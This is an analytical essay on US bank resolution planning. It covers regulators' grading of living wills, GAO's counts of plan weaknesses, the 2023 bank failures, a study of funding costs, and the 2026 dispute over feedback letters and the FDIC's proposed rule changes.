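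The FDIC's board was itself divided. Banking Dive reported that a majority of its five members voted for the deficiency in a closed session. Travis Hill, the vice chairman, voted against it and explained why in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (Hill, 2024). He wrote that the underlying problems with data and controls were longstanding and already the subject of several enforcement actions. He added that Citigroup was partway through a multiyear process to fix them, that its management had made this a priority, and that the process covered the specific concerns about its living will. Hill would have supported finding a shortcoming instead.

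The Federal Reserve did not explain its grade in the letter or the press release. Hill noted that a shortcoming was consistent with the Fed's decision, but he and the Fed may have had different reasons.

Hill's argument is stronger on remedies than on the plan itself. Another deadline might not have helped Citigroup replace its data systems any faster, and supervisors could already penalize the bank under the existing orders. But under section 165(d), regulators must judge whether the plan is credible and would facilitate an orderly resolution. If Citigroup had failed in 2024, it would have had to rely on the systems it had then. In 2022, Chopra had used the same enforcement history to argue for finding a deficiency, because it showed that the bank had trouble with these estimates even in normal times.

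The agencies could also have found a deficiency and set a realistic deadline for fixing it. They had given Credit Suisse about 19 months to fix its cash flow forecasts, and could have given Citigroup more than 90 days. If Citigroup had missed the deadline, the agencies could then have imposed sanctions, whereas after a shortcoming they needed another joint finding first.

Citigroup said it was investing heavily in its data and it remained confident that it could be resolved without taxpayers' money or harm to the financial system.

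### What the 2025 audit counted

In July 2025 GAO published counts of every weakness it had found in the agencies' feedback letters on plans from 2013 to 2023. The agencies had jointly identified 20 deficiencies. Eighteen were in the five plans they rejected in April 2016, and the other two were Credit Suisse's. GAO also counted 154 shortcomings, all but three of them at global systemically important banks. The figures for the eight largest US banks fell sharply after the 2015 plans:

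| Plans filed | Deficiencies | Shortcomings | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014 | 0 | 58 | Operations, such as shared services |
| 2015 | 18 | 25 | Governance, such as triggers |
| 2017 | 0 | 4 | Legal entity rationalization |
| 2019 | 0 | 6 | Reliable data under stress |
| 2021 | 0 | 1 | Data quality and management |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | Derivatives |

Across all banks, 150 of the 174 weaknesses (86 percent) were in plans from 2013 to 2015. But GAO had to classify 104 of those 150 itself, because in their letters on the 2013 and 2014 plans, the agencies discussed weaknesses without labelling each one as a shortcoming. GAO counted any passage that seemed to describe one. Without those two years, the decline is smaller but still large, with 46 of the remaining 70 weaknesses (about 66 percent) in the 2015 plans.

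The counts also weight every shortcoming equally. Citigroup's inability to recalculate its needs in a new scenario counts as one, as does a much narrower gap at another bank.

### Better plans, easier grades or less agreement?

Officials from both agencies told GAO that the plans had "matured". They said the early reviews dealt with fundamental problems, while later ones also examined whether the strategy made sense and whether the bank could carry it out. GAO found that banks generally fixed their weaknesses on time. The consultant Karen Petrou said in The Wall Street Journal's *Regulators Find Shortcomings in Resolution Plans at Six Large U.S. Banks* that the largest banks were making "steady progress".

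What the agencies found supports this. In 2016 Wells Fargo had not identified all its shared services, and JPMorgan lacked adequate models for estimating its subsidiaries' cash needs. By 2024 the agencies were complaining that JPMorgan could not change some of the economic conditions in its calculations. The number of findings fell even as the agencies began asking banks to demonstrate harder things. The number also fell most between the 2015 and 2017 plans, right after the rejections and the detailed guidance and before the 2019 rule reduced how often banks had to file full plans.

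The living wills may not account for all of the improvement. GAO counted no weaknesses in capital after the 2015 plans, and Federal Reserve officials said that a separate rule had helped. That rule requires the largest banks to have enough long-term debt and other resources to absorb losses in a failure. It sets binding numerical minimums, which a bank cannot meet by writing a better plan.

Some evidence also suggests that the regulators became more lenient. BNP Paribas ignored feedback and received a shortcoming. Citigroup also received a shortcoming in 2022, for a weakness that the agencies described in the language of a deficiency. When the weakness was still unresolved two years later, they did not upgrade that finding to a deficiency. Targeted plans also gave the agencies less new material to criticize, although they could ask for more. This suggests that they had become reluctant to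 declare a deficiency at a large US bank, though it doesn't prove that they would have passed the 2015 plans under their later standards.

Disagreement between the agencies explains less. GAO found that they disagreed seven times about whether a weakness was a deficiency and once about whether one was a shortcoming. (The seven apparently do not include the FDIC's votes in 2014 to reject whole plans.) If the harsher agency had won every time, there would have been 27 joint deficiencies rather than 20. But a weakness that only one agency considers a deficiency still counts as a shortcoming, so the seven disagreements cannot have reduced the total number of weaknesses.

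The agencies may have settled other disagreements before anyone recorded them. They now usually review the largest US banks' plans jointly, according to GAO, and their staffs try to agree on recommendations before the two boards vote. In the 2015 round, each agency first reviewed the plans separately. Joint reviews are probably faster and less confusing for banks, but outsiders are less likely to learn when one agency's staff originally wanted a harsher finding.

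The decline most likely happened because the banks fixed many of the faults the agencies had identified and the agencies became somewhat less willing to use their most severe grade. Citigroup's case fits both explanations. It was the only bank whose plan neither agency rejected in 2016, and in 2024 it failed a test that neither agency had set in 2016.

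## The bank failures of 2023 and the evidence on whether better plans helped

None of the eight largest US banks has had to use its living will, so nobody knows whether the plans that regulators now accept would make a failure less damaging. Regulators ultimately care about whether a failing bank does less harm than it would have done without a plan, but most of the evidence is about whether banks wrote more specific plans or changed their structure, contracts or systems to be easier to take apart.

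Living wills came closest to a real test in 2023, when three large US banks failed and the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse.

### Which plans the banks had filed

Section 165(d) did not cover any of the three US banks. It applies to holding companies, which Signature Bank and First Republic Bank did not have, as GAO noted in 2025. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had one, but it was below the general threshold of $250 billion in assets.

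SVB and First Republic had instead filed plans under a separate FDIC rule for large insured banks, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Chair Speaks on Resolution of Large Regional Banks*. The FDIC's *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) explains that a plan under this rule covers only the insured bank, not the whole group, and deals more with how the FDIC would take over the bank in practice.

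SVB had to file a resolution plan because its assets passed $100 billion in 2021. It submitted its first in December 2022, giving the FDIC several options, such as selling the bank whole or in parts. The FDIC had not finished its first review of the plans submitted that month when SVB failed three months later, according to *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork* by Tabitha Edgens of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. Signature failed before its first plan was due. In August 2023, Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said that the SVB and First Republic plans had contained useful basic information, but that "far more robust plans would have been helpful", Dodd Frank Update reported.

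Credit Suisse had plans in two countries. Its section 165(d) plan covered only its US operations, and the US agencies had found two deficiencies in it. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had developed a strategy for the whole group in which only the parent company would go into resolution. According to the law review article *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026), FINMA approved the bank's emergency plans a year before the collapse and called them "effective and ready to implement".

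| Bank | Plan on file | Regulators' view of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | FDIC bank-level plan | Review unfinished | FDIC ran it for 16 days, then sold it |
| Signature | None (first due June 2023) | None | FDIC ran it for eight days, then sold most of it |
| First Republic | FDIC bank-level plan | Basic but useful, the FDIC said afterwards | FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the day it closed |
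| Credit Suisse | US section 165(d) plan and Swiss emergency plans | Two deficiencies in the US; approved in Switzerland | UBS took it over with Swiss state support |

### What the failures tested

State regulators closed SVB on March 10, 2023, and Signature two days later. When a bank fails, the FDIC normally has to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, even if depositors above the insurance limit lose money. On March 12 the Treasury secretary approved an exception for both banks, which let the FDIC protect all their depositors. SVB's failure cost the fund about $20 billion.

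The FDIC took over SVB and sold it, which was one of the options in the bank's plan, and the parent company went through bankruptcy. Zhang's claim that US regulators "threw out the resolution playbook" for SVB therefore seems too strong, although the guarantee for uninsured depositors was extraordinary. Still, there is little sign the plan helped. The FDIC sold Signature, which had no plan, in half the time it took to sell SVB, but Signature was also about half the size and its buyer took only some of its loans.

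The time available probably mattered more. Before 2023, the FDIC's typical timeline for a large regional bank's failure allowed 90 days for the final stage. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) compared this with the actual failures, in which the FDIC had one day for SVB, two for Signature and four for First Republic. But the FDIC had already been monitoring First Republic closely for 48 days, since depositors began to leave in March, and it sold that bank without having to run it first.

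The invented bank described earlier needed two days just to prepare its bankruptcy filing. In a run as fast as SVB's, a trigger would have to come before most people noticed the run. That is an argument for early triggers and systems that can produce reliable numbers overnight, and against any strategy with a long final stage.

The failures also tested the bridge bank, a temporary bank that Wells Fargo's strategy had relied on. Both SVB and Signature lost large amounts of deposits and value after the FDIC moved them into bridge banks, and the FDIC now considers a sale over a weekend the best outcome. According to GAO, all eight of the largest US banks now plan for only the parent company to fail. The 2023 losses are more discouraging for the other large banks that file full plans, because most of them expect the FDIC to take over their insured bank separately.

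Credit Suisse is a better comparison for the eight because it was a global bank with a similar strategy. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the strategy. They chose a merger instead because it offered immediate certainty. They worried that imposing losses on shareholders and bondholders would spread the trouble, and that customers might not trust a recapitalized Credit Suisse. According to Zhang, the Swiss National Bank provided $108 billion and the government offered to cover about $10 billion of losses.

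The strategy also had a legal problem. It depended on a "bail-in", in which regulators make bondholders absorb losses, for instance by turning their bonds into shares. According to the FDIC, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission thought that doing this to American investors could conflict with US securities law. FINMA had called the emergency plans ready, but this problem was still unsolved when the crisis came.

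None of the four banks had a plan like the ones US regulators now accept from the largest banks, so we can't tell from the 2023 failures whether those plans would work. The failures do show that authorities may prefer a sale even when they have a usable plan. They might not have that choice next time if the bank is as large as JPMorgan, since it is hard to see who could buy it.

### Whether the documents improved

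The evidence that living wills became more specific is strong, at least for the confidential plans. Regulators who read those plans had much narrower complaints in 2024 than in 2016.

Outsiders can judge only the plans' public sections, and the early ones were poor. According to GAO's 2016 audit, a 2013 study by Jacopo Carmassi and Richard Herring found that the first public sections from the 11 original filers did not help investors discipline the banks, and that some did not even improve public understanding of the bank. Nearly all of the nine academics and credit rating agencies that GAO interviewed also found the 2012 to 2014 versions uninformative.

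In February 2015 the agencies told the banks to put more detail into the public sections, such as how they would resolve each material entity. When GAO went back to the people who had commented on the earlier versions, most said the 2015 versions were better but they wanted more. This is a small but fairly clean example of regulators asking for specific information and getting it.

Investors do not seem to have paid much attention to living wills. GAO read transcripts of investor conferences that five of the large banks held between August 2014 and June 2015. The banks generally did not discuss the plans, and only three analysts asked about progress on them.

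### Whether the banks changed

For the 2016 audit, GAO interviewed 25 companies, or 18 percent of those that had to file, and 20 other people, such as bankruptcy lawyers and consultants. Most of the ten larger companies and most of the other interviewees said planning had better prepared companies for an orderly failure or could reduce the risk to the financial system. One bankruptcy lawyer said it had made companies think comprehensively about failure for the first time.

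But around half of them did not expect a company to follow its plan in a real failure, because the cause would probably differ from the scenario in the plan. Officials at one of the original 11 filers told GAO that the planning had been useful but the plan itself probably would not be. A consultant similarly thought the value lay in the capabilities a company built while planning.

Nearly all of the larger companies also reported benefits for their ordinary business. One understood its subsidiaries better after improving its information systems. Most of the 15 smaller companies said they had gained little or nothing, often because their structure was already simple, but four saw some benefit.

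These interviews are useful but limited. GAO chose the companies rather than drawing them at random, and a company has reasons both to praise its preparations and to complain about the cost. The auditors also finished before the agencies rejected any plan, so the interviews are not evidence of what the rejections achieved.

Changes to contracts are easier to verify. In November 2014, 18 major global banks signed the industry protocol on delaying the termination of derivatives when a bank fails. A 2015 version also covered securities financing, and 21 financial groups signed it at its launch. The protocol bound only those who signed, and in 2017 regulators issued rules that made these delays mandatory for the largest banks' contracts. If one of these banks failed now, its trading partners would have much less freedom to close out their contracts immediately than Lehman's had.

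GAO also found that in at least six of the 11 original filers, the parent company had stopped issuing debt that matures in less than a year, limited its derivatives trades with outsiders, or barred its subsidiaries from guaranteeing its debts. Having little short-term debt makes a parent less exposed to a run.

There is less evidence that the banks became simpler. In mid-2015, a year after the agencies had asked for simpler structures, the median large US filer still had 1,496 legal entities, compared with 82 at the median smaller one.

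There is good evidence that banks changed in ways that should help if they fail. It is harder to say how much of this the living wills caused, because new rules on capital, debt and derivatives contracts encouraged similar changes.

### What happened to funding costs

Investors who expect the government to rescue a bank will accept a lower return for funding it. If living wills make a rescue less likely, the bank should therefore have to pay more for funding. *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested whether this had happened.

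They first estimated each bank's average annual cost of funding:

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{E}{V}c_E + \frac{B}{V}c_B + \frac{D}{V}c_D$$

*E* is the bank's equity, *B* its debt other than deposits, *D* its deposits and *V* the total of all three. Each *c* is the cost of the corresponding kind of funding. The costs of debt and deposits come from the bank's accounts. Nobody can observe the cost of equity directly, so they inferred it from share prices and analysts' profit forecasts.

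The study covered 159 listed US banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 had to file living wills. It compared each of the 23 with a "synthetic control", a mix of banks that did not have to file, weighted so that its funding costs had moved like the bank's own before the requirement. Because the largest banks had to file in 2012 and others in 2013, a single event affecting every bank is less likely to explain the results.

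After the requirement took effect, the 23 banks paid on average 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points) more for funding than their synthetic controls, or about 10 percent of their total funding costs. The cost of equity rose by about 80 basis points. The cost of deposits did not clearly change, as one would expect if deposit insurance already protects most depositors. The effect was larger at banks that posed more risk to the financial system in 2011.

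Multiplying each bank's increase by its assets gives about $42 billion a year for the whole group. JPMorgan's increase, for example, was 27 basis points on $2.27 trillion, or about $6.1 billion. Cetorelli and Traina interpret the total as a reduction in the subsidy banks received because investors expected rescues. They reported the same 22 basis points in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Services Research* (Cetorelli and Traina 2021).

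This is probably the best quantitative evidence that living wills had any effect, but the same large banks also faced new stress tests and stricter capital and liquidity rules, which may explain some of the result. The matching also could not fully correct for size, because the synthetic controls had, on average, less than a quarter of the 23 banks' market value.

The banks also reduced their leverage by about 1.5 percent relative to the controls by the end of the period. Equity is much more expensive than debt. Before the requirement, it cost these banks about 10 percent a year, while their other funding cost roughly 1 percent. If a bank moves 1.5 percent of its funding from debt to equity, its average cost rises even if investors expect a rescue as much as before:

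$$1.5\% \times (10\% - 1\%) \approx 0.13\%$$

That is 13 basis points, so much of the 22 could reflect safer funding rather than a smaller subsidy. Safer funding would also be desirable, but it is a different change. The higher cost of equity is harder to explain this way, because a bank with less debt should be a safer investment.

The study also compares banks that had to file a plan with banks that did not, rather than vague plans with specific ones. Costs started to rise while the plans were still poor, and in 2014 the FDIC's board considered all 11 original filers' plans not credible. Investors were hardly discussing the plans, so they may have been reacting to the new regime as a whole.

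The estimates for individual banks average 17 basis points for the five whose plans the agencies jointly rejected in 2016, and 53 for Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose plans they did not jointly reject. We would see this pattern if vague plans led investors to keep expecting a rescue. But this rough comparison covers only eight banks, and most of the data predate the rejections. The difference could easily reflect the kinds of business these banks do.

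### Whether regulators would use a plan in a panic

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the whole regime is badly suited to a crisis. A living will deals with one institution's distress, but in a panic, depositors and investors doubt many institutions at once. Zhang compares resolving them individually to saving one or two houses when the whole neighborhood is on fire. Measures that covered the entire system, such as deposit insurance in 1933 and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2008, calmed past panics. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve again offered loans to banks generally, on the same day the government guaranteed SVB's and Signature's deposits.

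Zhang adds that regulators would be too frightened to use a plan even when only one bank is in trouble, because they can't easily tell at the start of a run whether the problem will spread. SVB was unusual, with more than 90 percent of its deposits uninsured, but rising interest rates had caused losses at many other banks too. Officials also face intense lobbying for a bailout, and they have never tried the alternative. Zhang thinks Credit Suisse is the clearest example, because its problems were specific to that bank and the Swiss authorities still chose not to use their plan.

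The point about panics is sound, and Hoenig made a similar one in 2016. But even with emergency lending, regulators have to deal with the banks that have already failed. In 2023 the FDIC still had to run SVB and Signature, keep their staff and systems working, and find buyers. Better preparation could make that work cheaper, whether or not the government is supporting other banks.

The argument about fear is harder to answer. The US cases are weaker evidence for it than Zhang suggests, since section 165(d) did not apply to SVB. The FDIC's orderly liquidation authority, a Dodd-Frank Act power to take over a failing financial company, was also less available than Zhang says. It excludes insured banks, and GAO reported that it was not an option for Signature or First Republic. The FDIC could have used it only for SVB's parent, and only if the parent's bankruptcy would have seriously harmed financial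 stability, among other conditions. Credit Suisse remains a serious counterexample. A workable plan might still improve the government's bargaining position when it negotiates a sale, but the terms UBS obtained don't suggest that it helped much.

Zhang proposes giving regulators more practice. The Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs during the 2008 crisis, but launched 13 in two months during the pandemic, when it had earlier ones to copy. Zhang would similarly let regulators gain experience with less dangerous failures by lowering the threshold for the resolution regime to perhaps $25 billion in assets, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. This might well make regulators more confident, but it would also bring back into the regime many of the smaller companies that told GAO they had gained little from writing plans.

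Some people argue that living wills make banks better run even if nobody ever uses them. Zhang doubts the benefit is large, since updating a plan for the tenth or eleventh time may take little effort. That is plausible if the bank only has to edit a document, but four of the eight largest banks still fell short on the agencies' derivatives test 12 years after the first filings. A regulator can keep the exercise demanding by changing the test.

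### Preparation or paperwork

The banks object that plans keep growing without making anyone better prepared. In the early years, companies spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on their plans, at a cost of $500,000 to $105 million, according to GAO figures cited by Zhang. Edgens argues that the FDIC's review of the December 2022 plans was unfinished probably at least partly because the agency had too much information, and that regulators should say which capabilities they need instead of asking for ever longer plans.

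The FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDIC was not ready for the failure of a large regional bank in 2023. The agency lacked some of the staff and technology it needed, had not finished its internal guidance, and had not trained key people or run enough exercises across its divisions. Even perfect plans from the banks would not have fixed these problems. The inspector general made 11 recommendations, and the FDIC agreed to all of them.

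It is less clear that overly long plans caused the delay. The agencies had been slower than that with the early section 165(d) plans, so the FDIC would probably not have finished within three months anyway. Edgens's complaint about length is also not an argument against specific plans. When Gruenberg asked for "far more robust plans", he was responding to plans that the FDIC had found too basic.

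Feedback from potential buyers gave the FDIC a better idea of which details are worth having. Buyers wanted a well-organized online data room with complete and current information, including internal risk reports and recent liquidity figures. They offer less for a failed bank when they know less about it, and the insurance fund pays the difference. In April 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring long analyses of hypothetical failures under its bank-level rule, but it kept its emphasis on banks' ability to set up a data room quickly.

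Edgens would also have the FDIC stop judging whether a bank-level plan is credible, arguing that this makes people focus on grades rather than results. There is some risk of that, but a list of capabilities is only useful if somebody checks whether the bank has them. The largest banks improved most after regulators told five of them that their plans had failed.

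## Did feedback letters impose rules without legal procedure? The dispute and the retreat of 2026

Congress told the agencies to judge whether living wills are credible, but left them to decide most of what a credible plan should contain. They did much of this in guidance and feedback letters. In 2026 a member of the FDIC's board argued that the agencies had gone beyond the law.

Jonathan Gould, the comptroller of the currency, supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board. He had earlier drafted living wills for banks and checked the models behind them. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, a speech to banking lawyers in January 2026, Gould (2026) argued that the agencies had used guidance and letters to impose binding requirements without following the procedure for making rules. When he abstained from the FDIC's vote on the latest letters in May, he called the process "extralegal"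 (Gould, 2026).

### Rules, guidance and individual decisions

Under US administrative law, an agency that wants to bind a class of firms normally has to make a rule. It publishes a draft, invites public comments, responds to the important ones and publishes a final version with its reasons. Lawyers call this "notice and comment". A firm that objects to the final rule can ask a court to strike it down, for example because Congress never gave the agency the power to make it.

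Agencies use guidance to explain how they read the law or what they expect. They can usually issue it without asking for public comment, because it does not bind anyone. In principle, a firm can ignore guidance and comply with the law in some other way. The banking agencies have rules against using guidance to set binding requirements.

Agencies also decide individual cases, such as whether JPMorgan's 2015 plan was credible. They can do this without asking for public comment, and they can develop their standards case by case. A feedback letter about one bank's plan looks most like this kind of decision, but it looks more like a rule when the agencies send the same new demand to all eight of the largest banks.

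A bank may obey guidance that isn't binding because the alternative is too risky. Suppose it would cost a bank $50 million to follow the guidance, and another approach would work just as well for $20 million. A rejected plan would cost the bank $500 million in restrictions, extra work and lost business. The cheaper approach saves $30 million, so it stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of rejection by more than 6 percentage points:

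$$\frac{\$30\text{m}}{\$500\text{m}} = 6\%$$

The agencies have never published a passing mark, so the bank can't be confident that the added risk is below 6 points. It will probably follow the guidance even if its lawyers are sure it doesn't have to. It could in theory ask a court to overturn a rejection, but few banks want to sue the agencies that supervise them all year.

### Gould's examples

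Gould's main example was the April 2016 guidance. The agencies told the eight banks to "satisfactorily address" it in their 2017 plans, and the banks generally did. The agencies did not propose largely the same guidance for public comment until 2018, and they finalized it in 2019. Gould said he understood that the guidance still worked as binding requirements, despite language to the contrary.

Gould objected particularly to four capital and liquidity estimates, RCAP, RCEN, RLAP and RLEN, which are not in the statute. He said the models depended heavily on assumptions and lacked the rigor of other financial models. But banks have built the estimates into their triggers and their contracts with subsidiaries, so requirements that appear only in guidance could help determine when a bank files for bankruptcy.

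The invented bank from earlier sections shows why this point is serious. Its directors plan to file before liquid assets fall below $180 billion, the bank's RLEN estimate. If the subsidiaries need only $150 billion, the bank will file with $30 billion more than it needs. In a run of $25 billion a day, that is more than a day too early, and the bank could conceivably have survived. Public comment might not have caught the error, but it would have given outside experts a chance to criticize the method before banks wrote it into contracts.

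Gould made a similar argument about legal entity rationalization, which he said had led banks to reshape their organizations. "Guidance documents should not dictate the structure of bank holding companies," he said.

In May Gould added a more recent example. The agencies' 2024 letters had told the largest banks to develop an "assurance framework", a system with at least five elements for identifying, testing and reporting on the capabilities they would need in a resolution. He complained that the process had grown from planning to "planning plus capabilities" and then to "planning plus capabilities plus assurance of capabilities". He saw nothing to stop the agencies from adding more in the next letters.

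The assurance framework supports his case better than the 2016 guidance does, because it was a general demand the agencies made by letter, not a response to faults in a particular bank's plan.

Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He described "shortcoming" as a term "not found in law". It isn't in the statute, but the agencies defined it in their 2019 rule, after asking for comments. He also said that the agencies rejected the 2015 plans "based on expectations never before publicly articulated". He overlooked the 2013 guidance and the August 2014 demands, though the agencies had kept secret how they decided whether a weakness was serious enough for a rejection.

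### What Gould would change

Gould accepted that the agencies must keep section 165(d) plans because Congress requires them. He also thought it made some sense for the banks to write them, since a company's managers normally help prepare its bankruptcy. But the statute says only that plans must be "periodic", and he argued the agencies could require one every five to ten years, with updates only to information that had changed.

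He wanted the agencies to identify everything in their guidance that was binding in practice, and either withdraw it or propose it as a rule. In his view, the four estimates should have a sound legal and analytical basis "or, better yet," not exist at all. He also wanted the agencies to reexamine the triggers and playbooks that use the estimates, and to stop using shortcomings to push banks to do more.

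These proposals don't all follow from the same argument. If the problem is procedure, the agencies could solve it by proposing the four estimates as a rule and considering the comments. Gould would prefer to abolish them because he also doubts that the plans are useful. He thinks the failure of a very large bank will "almost certainly not" go according to plan, and that a "resolution planning industry" of regulators, bank staff, consultants and lawyers has an interest in keeping the work going. Someone could accept his legal argument and still want the agencies to adopt all of these requirements through the proper procedure.

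### The case for the letters

Few people seem to have defended the letters publicly against Gould. According to *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the agencies' leaders did not respond to his proposals for section 165(d) until May, when FDIC chairman Travis Hill was partly sympathetic.

The Financial Stability Board, the international body that reviewed the Credit Suisse case, restated its support for resolution planning in January 2026. Patomak Global Partners' *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty* reports that the board wants authorities to focus on applying existing standards, particularly on funding a failed bank and imposing losses on its bondholders. Patomak, a consultancy that advises banks on their plans, added that planning could improve a bank's data and that simplifying its subsidiaries could save capital. Neither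 the board nor Patomak addressed whether feedback letters imposed rules without legal procedure.

One of the best replies to Gould is that Congress itself required some of the letters, because the statute makes the agencies tell a bank what is wrong with a plan they reject. Another comes from earlier rounds, when Hoenig argued that bankruptcy law itself provides guidance. If he was right, the agencies did not need to make a rule before rejecting a plan with no realistic source of cash.

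Letters can also deal with problems that no general rule would cover. Wells Fargo had to map its services by region because it planned to sell regions, and JPMorgan needed better triggers because its strategy depended on filing for bankruptcy in time. A rule detailed enough to cover both would have contained many requirements that made no sense for the other six banks. Cleary Gottlieb's worry about pushing every bank toward the same structure applies more to detailed rules than to guidance, because banks can't depart from rules.

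This argument works only for letters specific to one firm. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) includes a template letter to 53 foreign banks and another to a group of large domestic ones.

Banks had also complained to GAO that the standard was unclear. If the agencies withdrew their guidance, they could still reject a plan, and the banks would know less about how to avoid rejection. Gould objected that in the May 2026 letters the agencies had left "undefined" what they would focus on in the next plans. His objection is reasonable, but if the agencies told banks this in advance without making a rule, they would be issuing guidance.

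Gould would presumably reply that the agencies should make a rule. The time this takes is a common objection, but doesn't seem decisive here. In August 2023, FDIC staff proposed a new rule for a separate set of plans, partly to codify earlier guidance and feedback (FDIC 2023). The agency adopted the final rule less than ten months later, in June 2024. The largest banks file section 165(d) plans every two years, so there is time to make a rule between rounds, although two agencies would probably need longer to agree on one.

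Making a rule wouldn't remove the need for judgment either. Wellman (2024), in *FDIC final resolution planning rule increases requirements on large insured depository institutions*, noted that the FDIC seemed to be keeping its freedom to develop its expectations further as it reviewed plans. Regulators still have to decide whether a plan satisfies the rule, and their reasons will influence what other banks write next time.

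Gould is right about general demands such as the assurance framework, but not about instructions that respond to a fault in one bank's plan. The 2016 guidance falls somewhere in between. The agencies eventually asked for comments on it, but by then the banks had little practical choice about following it.

### The letters of May 2026

On May 22, 2026, the agencies published their letters on the July 2025 plans. They found no shortcomings or deficiencies at the eight largest US banks or at 56 foreign ones, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026). Moore & Van Allen pointed out that at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming in every earlier round.

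The agencies also asked for much less. For most of the eight banks, they named only two areas to work on before the full plans due in 2027. They asked the banks to keep improving their assurance frameworks and contingency strategies, and to take account of changes in markets and in their own business. The agencies said they expected to test capabilities again, but gave few details.

The agencies also relied more on the banks' own checks. When they decided that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had fixed their derivatives weaknesses, they cited confirmation by the banks' independent risk managers and internal auditors. Moore & Van Allen attributed the lighter approach partly to the Trump administration's deregulation and partly to staff shortages at the agencies.

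The clean results are therefore hard to interpret. The banks had done some real work. According to the law firm, they had shown in exercises that they could speed up asset sales and draw on backup funding. But the 2025 plans were targeted ones, which contained less to criticize than full plans, and the agencies had become less inclined to find fault. An outsider can't tell how much each factor contributed.

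Gould called the letters "relatively benign" but said the agencies had treated a symptom of the flawed process rather than the flaws. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, Hill said the same day that the FDIC expected to talk to the Federal Reserve about "reconsidering elements" of the section 165(d) process. He wanted to remove or change requirements whose benefits did not justify their burdens. Unlike Gould, he did not say the process was unlawful.

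### The FDIC's proposal to stop judging credibility

The FDIC went further with its separate rule for insured banks, under which Silicon Valley Bank had filed its plan. On June 25, 2026, it proposed to stop deciding whether those plans are credible. The main differences between the two systems, and the changes the FDIC proposed, are as follows:

| | Section 165(d) | Insured-bank rule of 2024 | June 2026 proposal |
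|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the plan | The whole group | The insured bank | The insured bank |
| Who handles the failure | Mainly the company, in bankruptcy court | The FDIC | The FDIC |
| Legal basis | An explicit requirement in the statute | The FDIC's general powers | The FDIC's general powers |
| Who reviews it | Federal Reserve and FDIC | FDIC | FDIC |
| What they decide | Whether the plan is credible and would facilitate an orderly resolution | Whether the plan is credible | Whether the submission meets the requirements "in all material respects" |
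| If it falls short | Resubmission, then possible sanctions | Possible resubmission or enforcement action | Feedback |

The proposal would also cut more than half of what the plans must contain, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Banks would no longer have to invent a failure scenario, choose a strategy or estimate what the failed bank would be worth. They would give the FDIC facts it could use, such as a map of their computer systems and the times of day when they stop processing deposits and loans. The asset threshold would rise from $50 billion to $100 billion, and 16 of the 48 banks now covered would drop out.

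In effect, the FDIC would still require banks to submit certain information but would give up its adequacy review. It could still tell a bank that its map of computer systems was incomplete, but not that its strategy was unrealistic, because the bank would not have to provide one. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) notes that the FDIC would also lose its option under the rule to make a bank resubmit.

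Gould made a good argument for this change. The FDIC itself decides what to do with a failed insured bank, so he argued that asking banks to plan this was outsourcing the agency's own job. In the European Union, authorities write the resolution plans themselves, using information from the banks, and Cleary Gottlieb thinks the proposal would bring the FDIC closer to that model. The argument doesn't apply to section 165(d), because the FDIC has no comparable role in running a holding company's bankruptcy.

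The legal basis for insured-bank plans is also weaker. Congress never explicitly required them, and Gould doubts that the general powers the FDIC cited are enough. The FDIC did adopt the credibility test for these plans through notice and comment, but this better procedure did not settle the argument about what "credible" means. Several commenters on the 2024 rule still wanted to abolish the test because they considered it subjective and likely to be applied inconsistently.

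The FDIC would replace mandatory testing of banks' capabilities with a voluntary test and a discount on deposit insurance. A large bank would get half a basis point (0.005 percentage points) off its annual rate if it could fill an online data room for potential buyers within 48 hours. For a bank that pays premiums on $200 billion, this would be worth $10 million a year:

$$\$200\text{bn} \times 0.005\% = \$10\text{m}$$

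The test is clear, since a bank must supply every requested item to pass. But a bank can decline the test if it expects to fail it, and those banks are probably the ones the FDIC most needs to know about. Banks would also get at least four weeks' notice, whereas the FDIC had one day to prepare for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

Gould voted for the proposal. In *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he said he would also seek changes to the FDIC's structure and staffing to give its officials less incentive to expand the exercise again. At the same meeting, he warned that regulators could use the confidentiality of supervisory information to hide changes in policy. That warning is somewhat at odds with the proposal, which would abolish the public sections of insured banks' plans.

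The FDIC had begun to retreat before it proposed the new rule. In 2025 it waived some of the content required by the 2024 rule, including the failure scenario, by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. In June 2026 its board excused all the covered banks from filing in 2027. The FDIC may well have had the power to do this, but its actions show that regulators can use informal guidance to loosen requirements as well as to tighten them.

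The comment period ended on August 31, 2026. By early December the FDIC had not issued a final rule, and the agencies had not changed the section 165(d) rule.

### What this means for designing a similar law

A test for rejecting plans is harder to remove if it is in a statute than if it is in a rule. The FDIC created the credibility test for insured banks by rule and can remove it the same way, but only Congress can repeal the test in section 165(d). The agencies can still weaken that test by asking for plans less often, requiring less in them or never finding anything wrong. To prevent this, a legislature could require the regulator to decide whether each plan passes and to publish its reasons, which section 165(d) does not do.

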